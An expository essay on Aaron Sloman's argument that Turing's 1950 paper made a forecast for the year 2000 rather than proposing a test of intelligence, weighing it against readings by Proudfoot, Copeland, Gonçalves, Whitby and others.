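# Aaron Sloman's "The Mythical Turing Test": did Turing propose a test in 1950 or make a forecast for 2000?

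## Turing's 1950 paper and its forecast for the year 2000

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks that in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing forecast how well computers would play a certain game by about the year 2000, but did not propose a test of intelligence. Most readers find in the paper the idea usually called the Turing test, that a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in typed conversation.

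Sloman's short essay "The Mythical Turing Test" appeared in *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact* (Cooper and van Leeuwen, 2013), a volume of Turing's papers with commentaries by later scholars. In the table of contents, the editors write that Sloman "absolves Turing" of the test.

Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician. In 1936 he described a universal computing machine, the mathematical model behind the modern computer, and during the Second World War he worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher. By 1950 he was at Manchester University, which had one of the first working electronic computers. He published the paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, divides the paper's 28 pages into a proposal of a little over three pages, six pages on digital computers, and more than eighteen pages of objections, replies and plans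 for machines that learn. The forecast is a single sentence at the start of that last part. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a logician, remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Gandy thought Turing wrote the paper more as propaganda than as philosophy, to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines.

### Why Turing changed the question

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it within a paragraph. Answering it requires saying what "machine" and "think" mean. If ordinary usage settles that, he argued, the answer should come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. He instead offered a closely related question in clearer words. Some pages later, he called the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

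Ordinary usage would not have supported Turing's view in any case. Gonçalves cites a dictionary of the time that contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will, which made "thinking machine" nearly a contradiction in terms. One of Turing's first critics quoted that definition against him.

The new question is about conversation, a choice that followed discussions at Manchester in 1949 in which Turing disagreed with the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing had until then been content with chess as a first trial of machine intelligence. His opponents dismissed chess because it runs on fixed rules, and they demanded mastery of language. Typed conversation met that demand. It also suited Turing's own purposes, because questions and answers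 can cover almost any human pursuit without involving the body. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

### The imitation game

Turing first described the game with three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must determine which is the man and which is the woman by questioning them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he may reply that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can say the same. Answers should be written, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot identify the players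 by voice.

Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the game between a man and a woman. Turing gave no figures for this comparison, but suppose that interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100. A machine does as well as the man if they also decide wrongly in about 40 games out of 100 when it plays.

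Turing was also casual about who plays the other part. In the first version the machine plays against a woman, but by the end of section 5 a man plays B. Gonçalves counts four pairings across the paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced a 2004 reprint, considered these passages along with Turing's later remarks and thought it unlikely that the machine had to impersonate a woman specifically. In the version that matters for the forecast, the interrogator questions a human and a machine, knows that one is a machine, and has to say which.

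Turing's sample exchange shows how widely the questions can range. The player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine in the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

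Turing admitted only digital computers to the game, and he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones in operation in 1950. Admitting only digital computers is less restrictive than it seems, because one with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps from one state to another. The question is therefore whether a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program could play the game well. Turing answered it with his forecast, which gave a date and figures.

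### The forecast, term by term

Turing made his forecast at the start of section 6, just before the objections, saying that it would help the reader to know his own beliefs. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

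Turing predicted that within a few years of 2000 people would be able to write such a program. He did not predict that anyone would stage contests, although he did say that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which amounts to the number of binary digits (bits) it can hold. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer had about 2^165,000 possible states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits. A store of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had.

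Turing based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. He thought a store of 10^7 bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950, so storage had to grow about a hundredfold. He did not think the machines would need to run any faster.

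Turing was more worried about programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9, enough to fill the store if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested a simple "child" program that could learn. The storage figure makes the forecast stricter. A program that played well enough but needed a thousand times the storage would support what Turing said about the game but count against his estimate of the storage required.

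Turing used "average" interrogator to mean someone without special knowledge. Gonçalves points to a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing said that the interrogators should not be expert about machines. This may be because, as Turing had observed in a 1948 report, we feel little temptation to see intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Gonçalves infers that Turing expected experts to explain away the machine's performance. However, "average" could also refer to the average result over many people rather than a typical person, and anyone who wants to measure the rate has to use that sense.

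The interrogator has to share the five minutes between two hidden players, which leaves about two and a half minutes each if the split is even. Typing takes up some of that, so there is less time for reading. Turing did not say how to divide the time or how many games would make a fair trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* assumes a reasonably large number of games. Small trials can mislead, because a machine that interrogators mistake for the human in only 15 per cent of games in the long run will still fool three or more interrogators out of ten about 18 per cent of the time by luck.

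Turing's forecast was that the interrogator would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The interrogator has to name one player as the machine, so every answer is either right or wrong, and the misidentification rate would be at least 30 per cent. Tossing a coin would give the right answer 50 per cent of the time, so at Turing's limit the interrogator still does better than chance by 20 percentage points.

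In a simple model, the interrogator detects the machine in a share *d* of the games and guesses in the rest, getting half of the guesses right. The share of right answers is then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, which equals 0.70 when *d* = 0.40. So the forecast would still hold if the interrogator detected the machine in two games out of five, provided that the other three were pure guesswork. This is well short of indistinguishability, which would leave the interrogator right only 50 per cent of the time.

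The forecast's 30 per cent figure also differs from the standard in Turing's first section, where the machine had to cause as many errors as a man pretending to be a woman. Turing never said that interrogators go wrong 30 per cent of the time in that game. He also didn't say in the forecast that a machine that reaches this figure thinks or has passed a test.

### The second forecast

Two sentences later, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

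A poll could check Turing's forecast about popular usage, which is odd in a paper that begins by mocking Gallup polls. The two passages are compatible, since Turing refused to let popular usage decide whether machines can think but could still predict how it would change. Its relation to the forecast about the imitation game is less clear. Gonçalves reads the usage forecast as restating the game forecast in common language, and takes the 30 per cent as a round number for life in a culture that has got used to thinking machines. This may be too neat, because either forecast could come true without the other. Interrogators might fail in the game while the public still denied that machines think, or people might start to talk of thinking machines because of chess programs that cannot converse at all. Turing placed the predictions side by side but did not otherwise connect them. He called such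 beliefs conjectures, and defended them on the ground that conjectures "suggest useful lines of research".

### How the game became a test

Readers soon began to treat the game as a definition of thinking. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a founder of AI as a field, wrote that Turing had proposed an interesting definition, by which a machine thinks if it can answer questions well enough to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. They saw it as an advantage that the definition was "operational", meaning that it gives a procedure for deciding when the word applies. For example, an operational definition of "harder" might say that the harder of two minerals is the one that scratches the other.

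Shannon and McCarthy also saw a drawback in the definition: in principle, a machine with a stored reply to every possible input would satisfy it while doing nothing that we would ordinarily call thinking. Copeland points out that this objection applies only if Turing was defining a word. A definition has to hold in every imaginable case, including a machine with an impossibly large table of replies, but a claim about the machines people can actually build does not.

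Gonçalves reports that McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, saw the game as a description of the field's goal and never thought of running it as a practical test. Others applied the idea to actual programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described people's conversations with ELIZA, his scripted imitation of a psychotherapist, as a "striking form of Turing's test", and from the early 1990s the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner offered an annual prize for chatbots in Turing's name.

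By the paper's fiftieth anniversary, this reading was standard. In *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years*, a survey of the debate, French (2000) introduced the test as "a simple operational definition of intelligence". In French's summary, if the interrogator cannot tell the machine from the woman, the machine has passed and we will say that it is intelligent. French also noted that later accounts had replaced the woman with a person of either sex, and that many writers now described a single hidden player whom the interrogator must judge to be human or machine.

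French's description is not quite consistent. He insisted that failure proves nothing, because plenty of intelligent people would fail in the machine's role, and that Turing meant to give only a sufficient condition: anything that passes is intelligent, but other things may be intelligent without passing. A definition would have to cover those other things too. French therefore describes something weaker than the definition he called it, though it is still a test that ends in a verdict.

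Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, takes the change of name from "imitation game" to "Turing test" as a sign that commentators were reading an operational definition into the paper. Whitby adds that Turing was always careful to speak of "the game", but Turing did write "test" in the paper a few times. Still, the new name made it easy to look for a pass mark, and the forecast contained a number that could serve as one. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, says that a computer that fools the judge 30 per cent of the time passes the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the test from the forecast, treating the percentage and the time limit as settings that anyone who runs the test may adjust, and that Turing fixed only for his prediction. Sloman objects to both versions because both assume that Turing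 had proposed a test.

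## Sloman's argument that Turing proposed no test

Sloman taught philosophy at the University of Sussex before moving to the School of Computer Science at Birmingham. For decades he has urged people who study minds to work out how one might build them. His essay for the centenary volume mainly argues that Turing used the imitation game to make a technological forecast and to answer people who thought that machines could never be intelligent.

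Neither of these requires a test of intelligence. Suppose someone in 1900 had predicted that by 1950 aircraft would carry passengers across the Atlantic within a day. Anyone could check the prediction in 1950, and until then those who thought powered flight impossible would have a definite claim to deny. But the prediction would not define flying, since an aircraft that took two days would still fly. Sloman thinks Turing used the imitation game in much the same way, as a performance definite enough to predict and argue about.

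Sloman had made the point more bluntly before. In "Anthropomorphism and AI" (2011), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him as saying that Turing was "far too intelligent to do any such thing" as propose a test, and that the "mythical" test had led to "huge amounts of wasted effort". Her article came out two years before the centenary volume, so she was quoting an earlier text, although the essay's title also uses the word "mythical".

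The blunt version of Sloman's argument is that a test of intelligence would be a foolish thing to propose, and Turing was no fool, so he did not propose one. Even if such a test would be foolish, the inference is weak, because clever people do propose things that turn out to be mistakes. Shannon and McCarthy were clever, and they thought an operational definition of thinking had real attractions. The inference needs evidence that Turing himself saw what was wrong with such a test.

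### Why a test would have been a mistake

Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), revised from a 2007 paper, sets out the view of mind behind this argument. Sloman writes that the notion of consciousness is so ill-defined that scientists have no reason to discuss it except to show that it is worthless to them, and adds in brackets that Turing claimed the same about "intelligence" in 1950. That is a loose paraphrase, since Turing used the word "meaningless" for the question of whether machines can think. Still, it is the best evidence Sloman has that Turing shared his doubts.

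Sloman supports the charge of confusion with examples. Most people will say that someone who is asleep is unconscious. Yet many of them, asked on another day, will say that a person having a nightmare is conscious, since nobody can be frightened of a lion without being conscious. Sleepwalkers are also asleep by definition, but one who gets dressed, opens a door and goes downstairs must have seen the clothes, the handle and the stairs, and whoever sees things must be conscious. Sloman concludes that the single intuitive notion of consciousness is "mythical", and that people use one name for a family of different notions.

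The vagueness of a word could instead be a reason to propose a test, because operational definitions are meant to make vague words precise, and Turing's change of question on his first page can look like an attempt at one. But Sloman thinks that precise definitions have already failed in the study of consciousness. Philosophers introduced technical terms such as "phenomenal consciousness" (roughly, what an experience feels like) and "access consciousness" (roughly, information that is available for reasoning and report), and other writers then used them in different ways. AI developers build a machine that satisfies their own definition of seeing or having emotions, and colleagues with other definitions say that it proves nothing. A test of intelligence could lead to the same kind of dispute, with one side announcing a pass and the other denying that the test measured intelligence. That is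 a good reason to expect quarrels over a test, but it doesn't show that every test is useless.

Sloman would replace the single question of whether a thing is conscious with many questions about what different animals and machines can do and how they do it. He wants researchers to describe sets of requirements (what a creature or machine must cope with) and the designs that could meet them, and to study how the two are related. He calls this approach the "design stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system by how it is built to function.

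Sloman suggests that in many species the sight of a predator triggers the impulses to fight and to flee at the same time, and a simple competition between them determines which one wins. He calls this "proto-deliberative". A "fully deliberative" animal can represent several possible sequences of action, including ones that nothing in front of it has prompted, and compare them before choosing. If both kinds of animal ran from a predator, someone watching from a distance could not tell them apart, but the fully deliberative one could also do other things, such as plan an escape route before any predator appeared. Sloman complains that some researchers use "deliberative" for both.

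The word "introspection" is equally ambiguous. A program that checks whether two of its stored values are equal inspects its own state in a thin sense, and Sloman points out that by this standard every non-trivial program would be self-conscious. For him, serious introspection requires a part of the system that monitors the other parts while they work and keeps high-level descriptions for later use, such as a record that the current approach to a problem is making no progress.

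On this view, a single verdict of "intelligent" leaves out most of what a researcher would want to know. Sloman imagines a mathematician with no body, who gets excited when a proof is nearly finished and anxious when it looks flawed, but has never had toothache or walked uphill. (He says he almost became such a being for a week or two as an undergraduate, when he lay with his eyes shut trying to prove a theorem in set theory.) Asked whether this mathematician is conscious, Sloman would rather say that its design allows consciousness of types C88 and C93 and emotions of types E22 and E33, where the labels stand for whatever a good theory of designs eventually distinguishes. Denying that these are real emotions would be like denying that a circle is a real ellipse.

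The imitation game produces only a misidentification rate, which is even less informative than a verdict with reasons. Two programs could each be misidentified 35 per cent of the time, one because it reasons well and the other because it changes the subject skilfully. Sloman also holds that some mental abilities, such as learning to think about numbers, need not show in behaviour at all, and that nobody watching swirling rapids could report everything they are aware of, because speech and gesture cannot convey that much detail. A defender of the test can answer that an interrogator is free to ask about anything, and that people judge one another on the same limited evidence. That answer is fair if the aim is to decide whether to treat something as intelligent, but Sloman wants to explain how minds work, and a transcript provides little evidence for such an explanation.

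### The robot philosopher

Sloman then proposes a test of his own. He starts from the fact that people disagree about consciousness. Some intelligent people are convinced that experience has private felt qualities, which philosophers call qualia, and that science has yet to explain them. Other intelligent people think this is confused. Both sides have to accept that the disagreement exists, so a complete theory of the human mind has to explain how ordinary minds can arrive at either position.

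The test therefore requires a designer to specify one basic design for a robot that learns and develops. Some robots built to this design should notice things about themselves that they naturally describe as philosophers who believe in qualia do, such as Thomas Nagel and David Chalmers. The same design must also allow a robot that has studied philosophy, physics or psychology to become convinced that such talk is "misguided nonsense" and side with Dennett or Gilbert Ryle. Sloman adds that perhaps a robot should also be able to reach the conclusions he did and propose the same test.

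The designer may not simply install an opinion. Every feature that leads a robot into one camp or the other must have some independent use that could explain why evolution would produce it. Sloman's main candidate is metamanagement, his term for the ability to monitor one's own mental processes and intervene in them, for example by dropping a task or shifting attention. In 2003 he and Ron Chrisley argued that such a machine could sort its own perceptual states into categories it had made itself. The meanings of its labels would depend on its own internal workings, so it could not fully convey them to anyone else. Philosophers say much the same about qualia. This is a plausible start on explaining the believer, but it does less to explain the sceptic, and by 2010 Sloman's group had built only parts of the architecture. He acknowledged that "No designs proposed so far come close."

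Sloman eventually wanted to extend the idea to other old disputes. He wanted some robots to conclude with David Hume that causation is only the regular succession of events, and others to agree with Immanuel Kant that it is something more. Robots should also disagree about whether a mind needs a body.

Sloman's own test is mostly consistent with his rejection of a Turing test, because it tests a theory. Passing would show that a design can account for a puzzling fact about people, not that any robot is intelligent or conscious. French took success in the imitation game as sufficient for a machine's intelligence, whereas Sloman's test is one of many requirements that a theory of human minds must meet. An interrogator at a keyboard also could not run Sloman's test. A chatbot trained on the writings of both camps can argue for either on request, so the interrogator would have to look inside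 it to know whether its opinion came from monitoring itself or from copying Chalmers.

Sloman calls his proposal "a massive extension of all versions of the Turing test so far proposed", and the 2010 paper presents it as a new "Turing Test", in quotation marks. This wording is consistent with the later essay, since one can extend a test that other people built on Turing's paper, but it weakens the remark that Turing was too intelligent to propose a test. If Sloman can sensibly propose a test connected with minds, so long as it makes modest claims, then so could Turing. Sloman's reasons count against a test that gives a verdict on intelligence, so someone who believes that Turing offered something more limited can accept all of them.

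### Was the effort wasted?

The claim of "huge amounts of wasted effort" is hard to check because "effort" could mean either the years programmers spent on machines that imitate people or the work of scholars. In *Machines will think* (2020), a doctoral thesis on the imitation game, Gonçalves counts seventy years of commentary on Turing's proposal and finds that the "Turing test" developed independently, with only loose ties to the imitation tests Turing described. Some of that commentary was useful whatever Turing intended. For instance, the objection about a machine with a stored reply to every input led people to separate what a system does from how it does it, a distinction Sloman depends on.

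Whitby argues that programming aimed at success in the Turing test is neither genuine nor useful AI research, and that an operational definition of intelligence was the last thing the field had needed since 1966. Researchers in a young science need to know whether they are getting closer to their goal, and an all-or-nothing definition shows only that they have not reached it. But Whitby concedes that few philosophers or AI researchers would endorse the test as a guide to research if someone put the idea to them boldly. He thinks Turing's prestige gave the test an influence on them that their stated opinions don't show. That may be true, but an influence that researchers would disown leaves little evidence, so it is poor support for the word "huge".

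Unlike Sloman, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford accepted that Turing had set a test. They argued in 1995 that it had become harmful as a goal for AI, partly because it depends too much on language to guide a field that also includes vision and robotics. They also objected to defining AI as the imitation of human abilities, a position close to that of Sloman, who wants to study many kinds of minds.

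Their deeper objection is to the design of the experiment. Psychology students learn early not to build an experiment around finding no difference, because the experimenters may simply not have looked hard enough. A pass in the Turing test is a finding of this kind. Suppose interrogators can pick out the machine 70 per cent of the time. In a trial of 20 games, they would need at least 15 right answers to rule out guesswork by the usual statistical standard, and they would fall short in about 58 per cent of such trials. An experimenter who ran only one trial could easily conclude that the machine was indistinguishable from a human. With 100 games, the difference would show up almost every time.

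This objection is much weaker against the forecast, whose 70 per cent limit applies to a rate that anyone can measure, given enough games. Hayes and Ford therefore unintentionally give Sloman some support, since the figure works better as a prediction than as a pass mark.

In his 2025 defence of the test, Gonçalves replies to critics of this kind that AI's founders took the game as a picture of the goal and not as a test to run, and that the contests came from a later reinterpretation. If he is right, the test did not divert the field's early research, and the waste was mostly confined to the contests and the chatbots written for them, which is much less than Sloman claims. But a picture of the goal can also mislead, and Whitby complains about that kind of influence. Gonçalves sees the same influence as a benefit, so he and Whitby disagree about whether human conversation was a good thing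 for AI to aim at.

Gonçalves and Sloman both blame later readers for the contests, so they agree more on this point than their titles suggest. Hayes and Ford thought the test did damage but still believed Turing had proposed it, which shows that the harm, however large, is not evidence about what he intended.

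## What Turing's own words show

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, replies to Sloman's centenary essay, which repeats the remark that Turing was too intelligent to propose a test "with so many flaws". She agrees that Turing would not have proposed the flawed test, but she thinks the flaws belong to the behaviourist version, in which anything that behaves as if it is intelligent is intelligent. Her main objection is that Turing repeatedly called the game a test.

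Turing did propose a test in 1950, but that settles only part of the dispute. He could have proposed it without defining intelligence by it, without holding that passing it is enough for intelligence, and without making the figures in his forecast, 70 per cent and five minutes, the pass mark. Sloman may therefore be right on these three points even if he is wrong that Turing proposed no test.

### The word "test"

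Turing used the word "test" for the game four times in the 1950 paper, three times on pages 446 and 447 of *Mind* and once on page 454. All four uses are in his replies to objections. This fits Sloman's claim, quoted by Proudfoot, that Turing's prediction provided "a unifying framework" for answering them. Turing wrote that people who rely on Gödel's theorem to show the limits of machines would mostly accept the game "as a basis for discussion".

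Turing's use of "test" on page 454 is the easiest for Sloman to explain. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he worried about an interrogator who asks the players to name the suit of a hidden card. A telepathic man might be right 130 times in 400, while a machine guessing at random would be right about 100 times, so the interrogator could identify the machine. If telepathy is real, Turing wrote, "it will be necessary to tighten our test up", perhaps by putting the players in a telepathy-proof room. Anyone checking a forecast about the game would need the same precaution.

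That explanation does not work for Turing's reply to Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing called this argument "a denial of the validity of our test". Jefferson denied that a machine's words could prove that it thinks. His argument was not about how well machines would play a game by 2000, so the test Turing was defending must have been a test for thinking.

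Turing then compared the game, with the second player left out, to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether someone "really understands something" or has learnt it like a parrot. In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's author whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up such answers, Jefferson would no longer call its performance "an easy contrivance". An oral examination is a test, so this comparison is the best evidence against Sloman in Turing's paper.

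Turing also wrote of "our criterion for 'thinking'" on page 436, and Proudfoot gives this phrase even more weight than the word "test". Turing's quotation marks around "thinking" may show that he did not much trust the word. Still, a criterion is a standard for judging something, which a forecast alone would not need.

Turing returned to the question in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman, chaired by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing proposed "a particular kind of test that one might apply to a machine", in which a jury puts questions to a hidden player that is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The test needs the men because a jury that knew it always faced a machine could give the right answer without asking anything. Turing ended his description,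 "Well, that's my test."

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot explains that the speakers read from a prepared script and that Turing had made more changes to it than anyone else, so his wording was not a slip of the tongue. Sloman could reply that by 1952 Turing had picked up the language of his readers. Whitby accepts that in his last years Turing tolerated people reading the paper as proposing a test, and suggests that he had expected it to provoke controversy and wanted to change attitudes. But the comparison with an oral examination was already in the 1950 paper.

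### Whether he defined thinking

On his first page Turing wrote, "Instead of attempting such a definition I shall replace the question". He meant a definition based on ordinary usage, so the sentence does not rule out a definition of another kind.

Copeland finds better evidence in Turing's discussion of whether the game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one". Such a machine would think and yet lose the game, so winning the game cannot be what "thinking" means.

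Turing was blunter on the radio. When Braithwaite asked him to define thinking, he said he did not want to, and that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He did not see why the speakers had to agree on a definition. Several listeners complained to the BBC that the speakers had not given one.

Shannon, McCarthy, French and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges were therefore wrong to credit Turing with an operational definition. Hodges still described the game that way in 2014. Sloman is right to reject this reading, which many people have in mind when they talk about the Turing test.

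### Whether success is enough

Turing set aside the objection about machines that think differently rather than trying to refute it. He replied that if someone can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". This makes sense if playing well is strong evidence that a machine thinks, but playing badly is only weak evidence that it doesn't. He took the same view of his criterion for thinking, saying it would be unsatisfactory only if digital computers turned out to play badly.

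Copeland concludes that success in the game is "arguably" a sufficient condition for thinking, at least for machines that people can build. The broadcast supports limiting the claim to such machines. Newman pointed out that one could write a routine in an hour or two to find the best chess move by analysing every possible game, but that the Manchester computer would need thousands of millions of years to run it. Turing answered that this question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty". He was evidently thinking about machines that could reply while the interrogator waited.

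Turing also argued for accepting success in the test as enough. If nobody can know that a machine thinks without being that machine, then nobody can know that another person thinks either. People avoid this conclusion by adopting what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most of his opponents to accept the test rather than give up the convention. His argument shows that demanding more of machines than of people would be unfair, but not that the evidence is equally good in both cases, since we also know that other people have brains and histories like our own.

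Other remarks suggest that Turing held back from a firm claim. In the broadcast he said that one might call his proposal a test of whether the machine thinks, but that it would be better to avoid begging the question and call the machines that pass "Grade A". He said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, only "near enough for our present purpose". In 1950 he had also conceded that opinions would differ about whether one question could replace the other. So Copeland's "arguably" seems right. Turing treated a pass as a strong reason to say that a machine thinks, but he never explicitly stated that passing was sufficient.

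### Why success would count

That does not explain why fooling an interrogator should have anything to do with thinking. The philosopher James Moor, whom Proudfoot quotes, held that if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have "good inductive grounds" for calling it intelligent. We suppose that other people think because it helps explain what they do, and Moor saw no reason we could not conclude the same about a computer.

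This reading is attractive because evidence can be overturned. Proudfoot grants in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that the reading lets us weigh a machine's impressive performance in one game against its poor performances in later ones. It also fits the comparison with an oral examination, since examiners infer understanding from answers and are sometimes wrong.

Proudfoot objects that Moor treats the game as evidence about processes inside the machine, although Turing did not use it to investigate them. Newman said on the radio that the rules do not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". This point is weak, because an examiner cannot look behind the scenes either but still gathers evidence. A stronger objection to Moor comes from Turing's remark that as soon as one can see cause and effect working in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative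 donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. If so, good evidence about a machine's inner processes could make people less willing to call it intelligent.

In his 1948 report Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot builds her own reading on remarks like this. Turing illustrated the point with a chess experiment in which a poor player sits in a room and plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through a chess program by hand. He thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had, and said he had done a version of the experiment.

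Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of intelligence as something like colour. On one theory of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about anything.

This explains the design of the game better than rival readings do. Turing chose to count the interrogators' mistakes, to include a human player, and to keep out experts on machines. If he had wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have set it a list of problems.

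Turing's 1948 remark is about what people regard as intelligent, which may differ from what is intelligent, and it gives the properties of the thing as much weight as the observer's state of mind and training. Turing did not repeat the phrase "emotional concept" in the 1950 paper, where the interrogator also has a different task, to say which player is the machine. An interrogator could find a player brilliant and still identify it as the machine because it added too fast.

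Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment and compares it with the physicist Ernst Mach's method of gradually varying the conditions of an imagined case. For example, a stone falls to the ground from a small height. It would be odd if it lost this tendency at some greater height, even as far away as the moon, so the moon must tend to fall as well.

Turing varied the players in his game in a similar way. In one variant, a digital computer imitates a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, so nobody can predict its exact answers. If asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less. Turing thought an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Readers who accept that one machine can imitate another may be readier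 to accept that a machine can imitate a person. Gonçalves can therefore explain why Turing kept changing the players and never said how many interrogators to use. Both would be careless in a plan for a real trial.

But Turing did write about carrying out an experiment at the end of the century, which he said would give "the only really satisfactory support". He contrasted it with his two preceding paragraphs, which compared the mind to an atomic pile and to an onion, and which he called "recitations tending to produce belief". Gonçalves treats the passage about the experiment as part of Turing's propaganda because it comes just after that admission, but the contrast suggests that Turing meant the experiment seriously.

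Gonçalves also argues that nobody has run a real Turing test, because the machine would have to acquire its human failings by learning, without special preparation for the game. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the broadcast, where Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

Whitby comes closest to Sloman, since he thinks commentators turned a game into a test. He connects the game with Turing's wartime work. Codebreakers had inferred the Enigma machine's physical construction from patterns in its output, and the interrogator likewise must infer from typed answers what kind of body produced them. If the answers give no clue, the physical difference between people and machines cannot matter much. Whitby thinks Turing wanted to know how people would react to such a machine, which would explain why Turing also predicted a change in how they talk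 about thinking.

This explains well why Turing hid the players, but he could have used a test to change people's attitudes, and his reply to Jefferson looks like an attempt to do so. Whitby is also inconsistent about Turing's intentions. He dismisses them as a sidetrack, yet complains that commentators read the paper as closer to an operational test than Turing intended.

### What the experiment would test

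Gonçalves counts five places where Turing called his test an "experiment", but two of them seem to concern Turing's attempts to teach a simple child-machine. In another, Turing imagined someone asking why he did not try the experiment straight away, using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. He answered that his question was about "imaginable computers". This supports Sloman's view, because Turing could predict that someone would build such a computer before there was one to examine.

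The other two places are in the passage about waiting for the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Turing wanted to use the result as support for "the view expressed at the beginning of §6", where he had made his forecast. If average interrogators in 2000 had been right 65 per cent of the time, the result would have supported his forecast, while 90 per cent would have counted against it. The experiment therefore primarily tests Turing's forecast, as Sloman's reading requires.

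However, Turing introduced the forecast as his belief about "the more accurate form of the question", meaning his replacement for "Can machines think?" A good result would therefore also answer the replacement question. Anyone who accepts the replacement would learn something about machine intelligence from that result, while others would learn only that computers had become good at the game.

At least one early reader took Turing's 1950 paper as little more than a prediction. Before Turing's first broadcast in 1951, the BBC executive Christopher Holme wrote that Turing "does no more than declare his faith" in what was practically achievable in the immediate future. Holme was deciding whether Turing would make a good radio speaker, so his remark is weak evidence of what Turing meant.

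### The pass mark

Turing put a figure on good play only in his forecast. Elsewhere he wrote that a machine might "do well", give "a good showing" or play "satisfactorily". The figure was his estimate of how well computers would play, not a standard they had to meet to count as thinking. Organisers of later contests nevertheless used it to define these vague phrases.

Copeland and Proudfoot both accept that Turing proposed a test, but they base its standard on how often the man fools the interrogator in the original game. This standard can give a different result from the forecast. If men succeed in 45 games out of 100, a machine that succeeds in 30 fulfils the forecast but does much worse than the men. A machine that succeeds in 25 falls short of the forecast, but it outperforms the men if they succeed in only 20. In 1952 Turing changed the standard again, requiring the machine to fool a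 "considerable proportion" of the jury.

Sloman has a good deal of support for his view that the forecast's figures are not a pass mark, even from people who think he is wrong about the test. Neither the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Turing Test* nor Gonçalves treats them as one.

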